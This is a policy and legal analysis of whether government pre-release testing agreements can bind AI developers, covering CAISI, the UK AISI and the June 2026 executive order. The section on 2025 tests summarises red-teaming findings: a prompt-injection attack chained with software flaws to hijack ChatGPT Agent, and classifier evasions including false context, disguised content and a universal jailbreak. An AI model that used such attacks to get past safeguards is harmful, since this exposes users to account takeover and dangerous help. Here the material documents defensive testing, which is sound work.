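# Government pre-release testing agreements for AI models: their legal force in the US, the UK and the EU

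## What testing agreements promise, and what would make a promise binding

Several AI developers let government bodies test their most capable models before public release, under testing agreements that set out what the developer will provide and what the government will do with it. In the United States and the United Kingdom, these agreements are voluntary. As far as the public record shows, they give a government access to a model and findings about it, but no veto over its release. To make a developer delay, change or withdraw a model, a government needs separate authority from a statute or an order that a statute authorises.

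The signed texts of the main US agreements do not appear to be public, so outsiders know them mostly from press releases.

### The models, the testers and what the testers get

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so a model can qualify in spring and be well behind by autumn.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts access to such models into three levels. With black-box access, a tester sends queries and sees only the outputs. With grey-box access, the tester also sees some of the internal workings. With white-box access, the tester gets the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture and its training data. The paper, which Google supported, deals with private evaluators, but the same levels apply to government ones.

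Developers "frequently" give government testers versions of their models that the public never gets, with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's May 2026 press release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Safeguards are the refusal training and filters that stop a model from giving harmful help. If a model refuses every question about nerve agents, testers learn that its refusals work, but very little about what it could explain without them. NIST describes supplying these versions as a frequent practice and does not mention any duty to do so.

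The American tester is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST, the standards agency of the US Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It took its current name after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Its tasks, listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, include making "voluntary agreements" with developers, leading unclassified evaluations and helping industry write voluntary standards. None of the listed tasks gives it the power to approve or refuse a release.

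The US center is also small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reports that the center has no permanent leader.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British science and technology department and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute "is not a regulator", takes no responsibility for release decisions and does not aim to designate any system as safe. By contrast, the US federal agency that crash-tests cars also sets national standards, as ABC News points out.

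### Four separate questions

How much power a government has over a release depends on four things, which are easy to run together:

1. Must the developer give access?
2. Must it wait for the results before releasing?
3. Must it change the model if the testers find a problem?
4. Can the government stop the release, or withdraw the model afterwards?

An obligation to give testers access does not imply an obligation to delay release or to fix what they find. A developer that owes only access could grant it and launch the next day, and one that also owes a month's wait could then release the model with every flaw the testers found. A government can also have the power to stop a model without having the right to test it. The export-control order that took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market in 2026, for example, used a power that exists independently of any testing agreement.

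Developers can change a model in response to test findings even when no one has a right to require it. According to NIST (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic described concrete security improvements they had made as a result of CAISI and AISI testing their systems in 2025. Developers are equally free to stop cooperating. In September 2026, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. For Anthropic, this would be the second such refusal within a month.

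### What turns a document into a duty

Calling an agreement voluntary means that the parties chose to enter it. Whether they may then ignore it depends on the document's legal form. A tenant, for example, signs a lease voluntarily and still owes the rent.

The ordinary way for two parties to bind themselves is a contract, and a court looks for four ingredients before it will enforce one.

The terms have to be definite enough for a judge to tell whether someone has broken them, which is a real obstacle for AI testing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an account of the White House's unpublished framework for testing models, describes a definition based on "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, without a clear meaning for either. A company and an agency could argue at length over whether such a definition covers a given model. NIST presents the flexible drafting of CAISI's agreements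 as a virtue. Flexibility probably does help the agreements keep up with the technology, but it tends to make them harder to enforce.

For a promise to be binding, each side has to give or promise something in return for what the other promises. A testing agreement could meet this requirement easily enough if the developer provides access to its model and the government commits to expert testing in return.

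A promise is binding only if the parties intend it to have legal consequences. If they write that the document creates no legal obligations, courts will generally accept that.

The people who sign also need authority to do so. This matters more with a government than with a company, because under US law anyone who makes an agreement with a federal official bears the risk that the official lacked that authority.

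A memorandum of understanding records what the parties plan to do. It binds them only if its terms and the law make it a contract, and it usually isn't one because the parties didn't intend to be legally bound. NIST's table of agreement types describes the memorandum as "a non-binding agreement", although that entry concerns work with state agencies and public universities. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* also uses the term for the documents that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024. The label is good evidence that nobody meant to be bound, but it isn't conclusive, since a judge would read the terms and could find a contract.

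A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a more formal instrument. Section 3710a of Title 15 of the US Code lets a federal laboratory pool staff, facilities and know-how with an outside partner for joint research. NIST (2009) requires its own approval before any CRADA starts, and offers confidentiality for up to five years and a first option to license inventions. These terms are meant for sharing research and dividing up the results. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* suggests that CAISI's partnership with the data company Scale AI is a research agreement of this general kind. The partnership produced a test of 600 chemistry questions, on which Scale evaluated roughly 30 frontier models, but no product launch depended on it.

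A signed CRADA can be enforceable like other contracts, but the form alone does not show whether a developer must wait for anything. *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), NIST's blank template, has the parties describe their work in a research plan attached as an appendix and record any changes to the standard terms separately. Any duty to wait that a developer had accepted would most likely be in those attachments. It would not come from the statute behind the CRADA, section 3710a, which authorises the laboratory to make the agreement and imposes nothing on a company that hasn't signed.

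A statute can bind developers without their agreement. A legislature can require every developer within the law's scope to provide access to a model, observe a waiting period or make changes to the model, and it can back these requirements with fines or a power to withdraw the product. An order made under a statute can't go beyond what the statute allows. If a president issues an executive order telling agencies to set up a voluntary programme, the agencies must comply but companies remain free to stay out. An order that uses a power from Congress to restrict a product can bind a company immediately.

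| Form | Whom it binds | Remedy for a breach | Effect on a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | Nobody, unless its terms make it a contract | Usually none in court | None in law |
| Contract | The parties | Damages; sometimes a court order to perform or refrain | Delay, if there is a waiting clause and a judge acts in time |
| CRADA | The laboratory and its partner | As for a contract, subject to the agreement's own terms on disputes | As for a contract |
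| Statute | Everyone within its scope | Whatever the legislature provided, such as fines, injunctions or withdrawal | Direct, if it contains a waiting duty or a blocking power |
| Order under a statute | Those whom the statute lets officials command | The penalties in that statute | Immediate, unless a court suspends the order |

### Why damages would rarely delay a launch

The usual remedy for a broken contract is damages, a sum meant to put the wronged party in the position it would have been in if the contract had been kept. A testing body's damages are likely to be small, because it sells nothing and loses no profit when a developer launches early. It could perhaps prove some wasted staff time and computing. It is very hard to put a price on the loss that matters most, which is a government learning of a danger after the public has the model.

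Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer would earn $5 million a day by breaking its promise and launching 30 days early, and that the testers could prove $2 million of wasted work. The developer would gain $150 million and owe $2 million in damages, plus legal fees, months or years after the launch. The parties could agree on a larger sum in advance, but courts will not enforce it if it works as a penalty rather than a fair estimate of the loss.

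An injunction, a court order to do or not do something, is the remedy that could hold up a release. Judges grant injunctions at their discretion, mainly where money would not be an adequate substitute. To get one quickly in a US federal court, the government would have to show that it will probably win, that it faces harm money cannot repair, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour an order. The government may well have a good case when the testing concerns national security, but it also has to learn of the launch date and reach a judge before then. After a launch, a court can still order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

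### Two invented clauses

A testing agreement might include an access clause, under which the developer "will provide access before release", and a waiting clause, under which the developer "shall not release until the review is complete". Both clauses are invented for illustration. If each is part of a valid contract, the difference between "will" and "shall" matters little, because either word can create an obligation.

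A developer that launches a model without giving the testers any access has clearly broken the access clause. A court could award damages or, if the government went to court early enough, order the developer to provide access before launching. That order would delay the launch only until the developer provided access, perhaps a few hours.

Suppose a developer promises testers access to a model before release, but the parties don't agree on how long the testers will have, what level of access they will get, or which version of the model they will test. If the developer gives them black-box access on Friday evening and launches on Monday, it has probably kept its promise. US contract law requires good faith in performing a contract, so giving testers ten minutes with a deliberately crippled version might count as a breach. But a judge is much less likely to add a three-week review that the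 parties left out.

The waiting clause bars release until the government's testing is complete, and a court could enforce that by injunction. The parties would then argue over "release" and "complete", which the agreement doesn't define. "Release" might or might not cover a preview for selected customers. "Complete" is the bigger problem, because testers could in effect veto a release by never finishing. A judge would probably imply a reasonable time limit, and a careful drafter would set a final date. The developer's lawyers would also look for a right to end the agreement on notice, which might let the developer avoid the wait altogether.

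Even a fully enforceable promise to delay release until testing ends would control only the timing. If the testers finished on Thursday and concluded that the model gives serious help to someone building a biological weapon, the developer could still release it on Friday. Preventing that would require either a further promise, such as one not to release the model while the testers object, or a statute giving the government power to block the release.

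A court could not enforce either clause in a non-binding memorandum. A statute with the same wording would bind even developers that had not signed an agreement, and penalties would no longer depend on the testers' losses.

NIST's public descriptions of the agreements resemble the access clause. NIST says the 2024 documents set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models "prior to and following their public release". Its account of the 2026 agreements mentions "voluntary product improvements" but no waiting period or veto.

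### Which texts are public

NIST has published two announcements covering the US agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but apparently none of the signed texts. The blank template for a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is public, but neither announcement identifies any of the five agreements as a CRADA. The British paper of 2023 is a policy statement that shows how the government understood its institute's role, but it doesn't show what any developer signed.

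The contents of the White House framework are even harder to determine. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the administration had no plans to publish it, and *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Axios's account of its contents, including a 30-day government review before release, comes from unnamed people whom officials had briefed.

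A press release that mentions no duty to wait is weak evidence that none exists, since agencies do not usually list contract terms in their announcements. NIST's wording is stronger evidence. It has good reason to make its agreements sound substantial, yet it repeatedly calls them "voluntary", and uses the same word for the improvements that follow from its findings. This makes a veto unlikely, though one company's agreement could still contain a narrower term, such as a minimum number of days for testing.

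Without dated reports from CAISI, outsiders cannot check whether a developer launched a model before or after its review ended. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, but it has since stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News. In August, Congress began asking why.

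## The US agreements with five developers, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first developers to sign, and NIST announced their agreements on 29 August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. According to NIST, CAISI had by then renegotiated its earlier partnerships, so all five companies probably now work under terms that the Trump administration has shaped.

### From safety research to national security

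The two announcements came twenty months apart and describe rather different work. In 2024, NIST expected joint research on how to measure a model's capabilities and reduce its risks. It planned to work closely with the British institute to give both companies feedback on "potential safety improvements". The 2026 release has "national security testing" in its title and does not mention the British institute. It also lists a clear view of "the state of international AI competition" among the government's goals.

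NIST attributes the new terms to directives from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and to America's AI Action Plan, the administration's policy programme of July 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* explains that the plan makes CAISI the lead for national security assessments of models. The plan also tells regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law. That instruction could matter more than the agreements, because a CAISI finding has no legal force of its own, but a regulator could rely on one when applying existing law.

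NIST doesn't name the companies that renegotiated. Tom's Hardware identifies them as OpenAI and Anthropic, which fits the 2024 announcement. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* paraphrases NIST's sentence about the renegotiation as if the three new signatories already had partnerships. Neither outlet says when the renegotiation happened or which clauses changed.

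Anthropic kept its testing agreement while it was in open conflict with other parts of the government, but the agreement evidently did not protect it from them. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk because it had refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. A federal judge called the designation "Orwellian", and two lawsuits were still pending in May.

### Whether Meta has joined

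Tom's Hardware wrote in May that every major US frontier lab now took part, but its count left out Meta. In late June, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the administration was pushing Meta, the last holdout among the major US developers, to submit its models for review. Meta expected to sign soon. On 20 July, however, *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*, a Reuters story carried by CNA, listed the same five companies as working with CAISI, still without Meta.

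Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026) reports that a Meta spokesperson confirmed the company was invited to White House talks on voluntary testing. Meta's representatives attended, according to Kommersant's *Белый дом договорился с IT-гигантами о проверках ИИ-моделей*, a Russian summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. But as of early December 2026, neither Meta nor NIST seems to have announced a signed agreement between the company and CAISI.

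Meta's case is better evidence of whether developers must give access than any press release. Meta, one of the largest US developers, went without an agreement for almost two years after the first ones, and officials responded by pressing it to sign. They would presumably have mentioned a legal power to demand the model if they had held one.

### Memorandum, research agreement or something else

*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the 2024 memoranda as "non-legally binding agreements". Such memoranda are usually not binding, but the description is a trade journalist's interpretation and doesn't appear in NIST's announcement.

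The form of the 2026 documents, which contain the five developers' current terms, is harder to establish because NIST calls them only "agreements". NIST is more specific about some other CAISI arrangements. Its CAISI news page lists a research agreement, or CRADA, with OpenMined, a non-profit, and a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing.

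The agreements could be either CRADAs or memoranda. The May release mentions "targeted research" alongside the testing, and a CRADA would suit companies that hand over unreleased models and want their secrets protected. But the agreements build on partnerships that began as memoranda, and NIST could easily have announced an upgrade to CRADAs if there had been one. The five companies may also have different kinds of agreement.

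### Access, secrecy and exit

NIST's descriptions of the agreements are clearest about access. The 2024 memoranda covered access to "major new models" before and after release. The 2026 agreements cover evaluation before a model is public, assessment after deployment, and other research. NIST doesn't say which models count as major, how many days before launch CAISI gets them, or whether testers ever receive the weights.

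The "more than 40" evaluations in NIST's announcement probably weren't all pre-release tests, because the preceding sentence also mentions testing after release and other research. Some of the evaluations concerned advanced models that were still unreleased in May 2026. The developers may not have finished those models, or may never have meant to sell them, so the lack of a release doesn't show that CAISI had held them back.

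The agreements "support testing in classified environments", so government experts can ask questions about weapons or cyberattacks that are too secret to type into a company's ordinary servers. But if a finding depends on classified information, the developer's engineers may lack the clearance to hear all of it, which would make the fault harder to fix. NIST doesn't discuss this problem.

Officials outside CAISI also see findings. Evaluators from across government may take part in the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials from several agencies who specialise in the national security risks of AI. NIST has published no confidentiality terms for these arrangements. The federal Trade Secrets Act provides a minimum level of protection by making it a crime for government employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. A developer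 could still ask for stricter terms, for instance on which agencies may see a model with its safeguards removed.

Neither announcement commits CAISI to publishing its findings. The American and British institutes did publish joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, after the companies had released the models. CAISI can assess some models without an agreement. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download. A report on a model that is already available can inform buyers, but it comes too late to affect the launch.

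There is no official description of how a developer can leave its agreement. A developer can leave a non-binding memorandum at any time. If any of the 2026 documents is a contract, its notice period would matter. But a developer might be able to avoid a test without leaving, by arguing that the agreement doesn't cover its next model.

| Question | What NIST's announcements support | Most likely answer |
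|---|---|---|
| Must the developer give access? | The 2024 memoranda set up a "framework" for it; the 2026 agreements "enable" it | Expected under both, but probably not enforceable; a signed text could be firmer |
| Must it wait for the results? | No mention of a waiting period | No under the 2024 memoranda; probably no under the 2026 agreements |
| Must it change the model? | "Potential safety improvements" in 2024, "voluntary product improvements" in 2026 | No |
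| Can the government stop or withdraw the model? | No mention of such a power | Not through CAISI; another agency would need its own legal power |

The third answer is the firmest, because NIST addresses the point directly and chose the word "voluntary". The second rests on silence.

Among the new signatories, only Microsoft's own description of its agreement is easy to find. Its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, wrote that the agreements would support "collaborative work to test Microsoft's frontier models", assess safeguards and reduce risks to national security and public safety, according to Fox Business. Microsoft also announced a similar agreement with the UK institute. Crampton presents testing as a way to build trust in a product, and the passage Fox Business quotes contains no condition on release.

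### An office without a statute

CAISI couldn't have imposed a waiting period on its own. Congress never passed a law to create it. The Commerce Department set up the original institute inside NIST after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. When President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, the institute continued, because a department can organise research inside one of its own agencies without a special law. NIST's statute covers measurement, research and standards, but gives the agency no power to license AI models, fine their developers or order a product off the market.

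This arrangement has let CAISI start work quickly but also makes the office easy to change. Lutnick renamed it and gave it new priorities, and a later secretary could do the same or close it. Tom's Hardware noted in May 2026 that the center "still lacks permanent legal standing". Members of Congress have introduced bills to write it into law, but none had passed by then.

CAISI's leadership has been just as unsettled. In April 2026 the White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, four days after he became director. Officials reportedly disliked his ties to Anthropic, though he had given up shares in the company and moved across the country to take the job. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, the Commerce agency that oversees CAISI, stepped in temporarily and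 was still acting director in November, according to ABC News.

None of this voids an agreement, because the other party is the government, not the director. But a memorandum with little legal force depends heavily on the people who carry it out. A developer that gives CAISI a dangerous, unprotected model is trusting a particular team to handle it well, and that team has had at least three heads in a year.

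### The June 2026 restrictions

In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up a new process for reviewing models, including a 30-day review. About a week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. The story, which Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Five months later, the Associated Press also found that the center had stopped making its research public, which supports the story's central claim.

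CAISI could still test models internally and coordinate with other agencies, so the restriction didn't end the agreements or suspend anyone's access. According to the same people, the White House had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Removing the announcement would not have ended those agreements.

The dispute behind the order was partly about who should do the testing. Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted evaluations to give more weight to national security. Some other officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national security memorandum from the same week named security officials, but not CAISI, in its passage on AI threats. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, warned that an overzealous process, whoever ran it, could slow deployment.

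OpenAI sided with CAISI. It called for the office to have more resources and responsibilities, and in August it asked the administration to put the Commerce Department's AI specialists at the center of any cyber testing, Khaleej Times reported. One plausible reason is that CAISI has technical staff whom the companies know and respect. Another is that CAISI cannot block a product, so a developer might well prefer it to security agencies with stronger powers and less interest in explaining themselves.

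In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials there. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center, so their influence apparently predates the June order. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce and argued that the center's leaders should be closer to where decisions were made.

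The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry. Others think the connection could bring the center more attention and money.

CAISI still publishes some material. Under the center's new name, NIST lists a document on how companies should prepare for and respond to incidents while they train and evaluate AI systems. Such general guidance is useful, but it doesn't reveal what CAISI found in a particular company's model.

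CAISI's legal position is the same as before June, but a worrying finding may now reach Cairncross's office sooner, and from there an agency with blocking powers. No public record shows this happening.

### What the 2025 tests changed

In 2025, both companies with agreements described what CAISI and AISI had found in their systems. These accounts are the best public evidence that findings can matter without a legal duty.

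One of these systems was ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025. It can browse websites and operate a virtual computer on a user's behalf. This makes it a tempting target, because anyone who takes control of it also gets access to whatever the user has let it reach. OpenAI gave CAISI early access so that CAISI's staff could learn how the system was built. CAISI then attacked the released version to look for weaknesses (red-teaming).

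CAISI found two security flaws that were new to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), the testers first thought the flaws were useless because other protections blocked attempts to exploit them. They then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI itself, in which an outsider manipulates an agent into following the wrong instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, it could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report.

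This is a good example of what a specialist tester adds, because someone who checked only the software might have dismissed the two flaws, and someone who checked only the model's behaviour would probably have missed them.

From May 2025, AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI gave AISI's testers unreleased versions of its safeguards, model variants with fewer restrictions and some of its internal policy guidance, which let them see why an attack had failed and adjust the next one. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI made engineering fixes in response to some of them, changed how it enforced its policies and further trained the classifiers, the separate AI models that screen conversations for harmful content. The one-day repair applied only to the two flaws CAISI found,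 not to the weaknesses AISI reported over this longer exchange.

Both institutes tested several versions of the classifiers that guard Anthropic's Claude models, including on Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 before release, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Anthropic gave them models with protection ranging from none to full, along with the scores that the classifiers assigned. Testers can use those scores to tell whether a failed attack came close to succeeding.

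Anthropic's account lists the kinds of weakness found, but not how many there were or how long repairs took. Some attacks misled the classifiers with false context in the text they were screening, and Anthropic patched those weaknesses. Others disguised the harmful content. The most important discovery was a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic judged that a patch for that one method would be too narrow, so it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.

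### Would a developer delay a launch?

Voluntary testing made a practical difference in these cases, because the testers found serious problems that the companies had missed, and the companies fixed them although nobody could have forced them to. But this does not establish that a developer would hold back a finished model because CAISI had doubts about it.

The two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were very easy to act on. The testers could demonstrate the attack, which left little to dispute, and the repair took a day. OpenAI also had a strong commercial reason to make it, because customers would not keep using an agent that let strangers into their accounts. CAISI was attacking a version that OpenAI had already released, so the findings could not delay the launch.

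Anthropic's redesign is harder for a sceptic to dismiss. Rebuilding a safeguard system takes far more work than patching a software flaw, and Anthropic did it because outside testers had shown that the old structure was weak. But the company already wanted strong classifiers, which it had built to satisfy its own safety policy. The testing also covered several versions during development, when a redesign need not delay a launch, and Anthropic does not mention postponing any launch as a result.

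None of the published cases resembles a finding that would really test a developer's restraint. Suppose CAISI's experts conclude, partly from classified information, that a new model would help a moderately skilled person make a dangerous pathogen. The company's own biologists disagree, based on the evidence they are allowed to see. There is no single fault to patch, and the remedy is two months of further training that would also make the model worse at legitimate biology. At the invented figure of $5 million a day from the earlier example, the delay would cost about $300 million. The company could also believe, with some reason, that it can launch now and tighten the safeguards later.

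The published cases are also a selected group, because the companies wrote the accounts and both they and the institutes had good reason to publicize work that had gone well. For most of CAISI's evaluations, the public doesn't know what the testers found or how the developer responded. Some developers may have quietly delayed a release after a bad result, while others may have gone ahead almost immediately.

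There is no public case of a developer moving a launch, despite serious harm to its own interests, after a CAISI warning it disagreed with. One such case, with a date for the warning and evidence of the disagreement, would be better evidence of whether the agreements constrain developers than another dozen successful patches.

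## The June 2026 executive order and its 30-day review

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, calls for a voluntary review of AI models with strong hacking abilities. A developer that takes part lets the government use such a model for up to 30 days before selected outside partners get it. The order imposes no duty on developers to delay a release and gives the government no power to block one. It gives a leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency.

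The administration had resisted most AI regulation. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, it changed course after models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber proved able to find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. This probably explains why the order's test for a model concerns only cyber capabilities. A model that gave expert help with pathogens but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it, though CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

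### From a developer's request to trusted partners

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's official text in the Federal Register, sets out the procedure in section 3. Trump gave three bodies 60 days to design it: the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, part of Homeland Security and unrelated to CAISI). They had to consult several White House officials and, through the director of NIST, the Commerce Department. The procedure has five steps.

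1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". Only the developer decides whether to ask.
2. The government assesses the model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark, which the three lead agencies develop and maintain.
3. The NSA director determines whether the model is covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Pentagon.
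4. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days, subject to terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer decides whether to do this as well.
5. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" together. These partners get the model early, partly so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

The order's text describes the third step less clearly than most summaries do. It assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, but the previous sentence uses "determination" to mean deciding where to set the threshold. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) and Mondaq both treat the director's authority as including the decision about which models cross it. That interpretation is probably right, since someone has to apply the threshold for it to be of much use.

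Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that an intelligence agency, not a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final decision on whether a model is covered. The agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is covered without learning why, and the order provides no appeal. Cooley contrasts this with the EU AI Act, whose criteria for classifying systems are public.

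Designation alone does not require a developer to do anything. The developer of a covered model can still decline to provide access, or stop providing it after two days.

### When the 30 days run

Developers provide access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Several summaries, including TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*, shorten this to 30 days before release, but release to partners and to the public can be weeks apart.

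Suppose a developer plans to release a model to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. The government's access could start around 1 September, two months before the public launch. The order sets no minimum period between the two releases, so the second month would be the developer's choice, and both releases could instead happen on the same day.

The order sets 30 days as the maximum length of the review, so a three-day review would also comply with the order. The period depends on a date that the developer plans, and the order has no provision for moving that date if the testers need more time or find something alarming.

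Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a non-profit's lawsuit to make the review's rules public, describes the government's access as "exclusive". The order does not use that word. It gives the government access first, but the phrase "other trusted partners" implies that the government is one of the partners.

The order doesn't name the other partners. An earlier passage on cyber defence gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of organisations that might use covered models, so similar partners seem likely. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that nobody outside the process knew whether foreign governments could qualify. This matters to the British institute, AISI, given the request that US testers examine models before it does.

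Mondaq points out that the government gets a say in which models need special treatment and in who receives them early. Influence over early access could be the most valuable thing the government gains from the order. A security company that can use the best available model a month before its competitors has a commercial advantage, and officials would help decide which company gets it.

### What the no-licensing clause leaves alone

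Section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize the creation of" any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* concludes on this basis that the framework is "expressly voluntary" and not a licensing or preclearance regime.

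That reading of the framework is correct, but the clause is narrower than it might sound. It bars officials from using section 3 as their authority for a licensing scheme, without preventing them from restricting a model under some other authority.

Section 5(a) removes most of the doubt by stating that nothing in the order shall impair or affect "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". An agency that could lawfully restrict an AI model before the order could therefore still do so afterwards. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export-control law against Claude Fable 5. The order also left in place the Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used to make developers report on their most powerful models.

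A developer couldn't enforce the no-licensing clause in court, because section 5(c) provides that the order creates no rights against the United States. It could still sue an agency for exceeding its authority under the statute it relied on. The developer's lawyers would surely quote section 3(c) as evidence of the president's policy, but a judge would decide the case on the statute.

If an agency announced that no covered model could launch without NSA approval and cited only section 3, the clause would defeat that requirement immediately. But the requirement would very likely fail even without the clause, because the order identifies no statute under which a president could require licences for AI models, so the clause looks more like a political assurance than a legal protection.

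On 4 August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators pressed the administration on its "unpredictable oversight" of frontier models, according to Warner's office (2026). Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (U.S. Senate, 2026) asked which legal authorities officials intended to use to restrict a model's development, release, export or continued deployment, and gave them 30 days to answer.

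An executive order also can't give companies legal protection that only Congress can provide. The order called for a clearinghouse where industry and government could share information about software flaws and fix them, and the White House launched it in July as GOLD EAGLE. Protect Democracy argues in its complaint that companies can share this information safely only because a 2015 statute protects them from liability. That protection was due to lapse on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended it, and a senior official conceded that without an extension "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

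### Can a developer really say no?

Some lawyers doubt that the review will be voluntary in practice. The full title of Ropes & Gray's note refers to "mandatory implications", and Mondaq expects participation to be nearly compulsory because developers that stay out risk national security scrutiny and damage to their reputations. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the process a "de facto licensing regime" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

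The pressure is surely real, and the action against Fable 5 made it stronger. A developer that skips the review now knows that officials have another way to stop its model, and that they might use it knowing less about the model than they would have learned from a review. Still, "licensing" overstates the pressure, because launching without a legally required licence is itself illegal, while skipping this review is not. Officials who want to stop the model of a developer that skipped it have to find a statute that fits the facts and defend their use of it.

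### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May. According to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), he called off the signing because he disliked "certain aspects" of the text, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. He was concerned that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

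The May draft had a 90-day review period, but accounts differ on whether it was mandatory. The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* describes it as mandatory and reports that the draft would have given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that submission was already voluntary in the draft and only the length of the review changed. Trump therefore dropped a mandatory waiting period only if The Next Web is right. IAPP's version seems somewhat more likely, because a mandatory review would have needed a statute behind it and neither account names one.

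There doesn't seem to be good public evidence for the claim that industry asked for 14 days. The reporting is clearer about who wanted a lighter order than about who defended the 90 days. Cairncross and Bessent, who pressed for more weight on national security, may have favoured a long review, but nothing shows that either insisted on 90 days.

Both sides had reasons to care about the length of the review, even though it was voluntary. Defenders can use the time to find and patch flaws in hospital or banking software before attackers get the same model, and that work can take months. At the invented figure of $5 million a day from the earlier example, holding back a finished model would cost a developer $450 million for 90 days, compared with $150 million for 30. A developer that expected pressure to take part would bargain over the length as if the review were compulsory.

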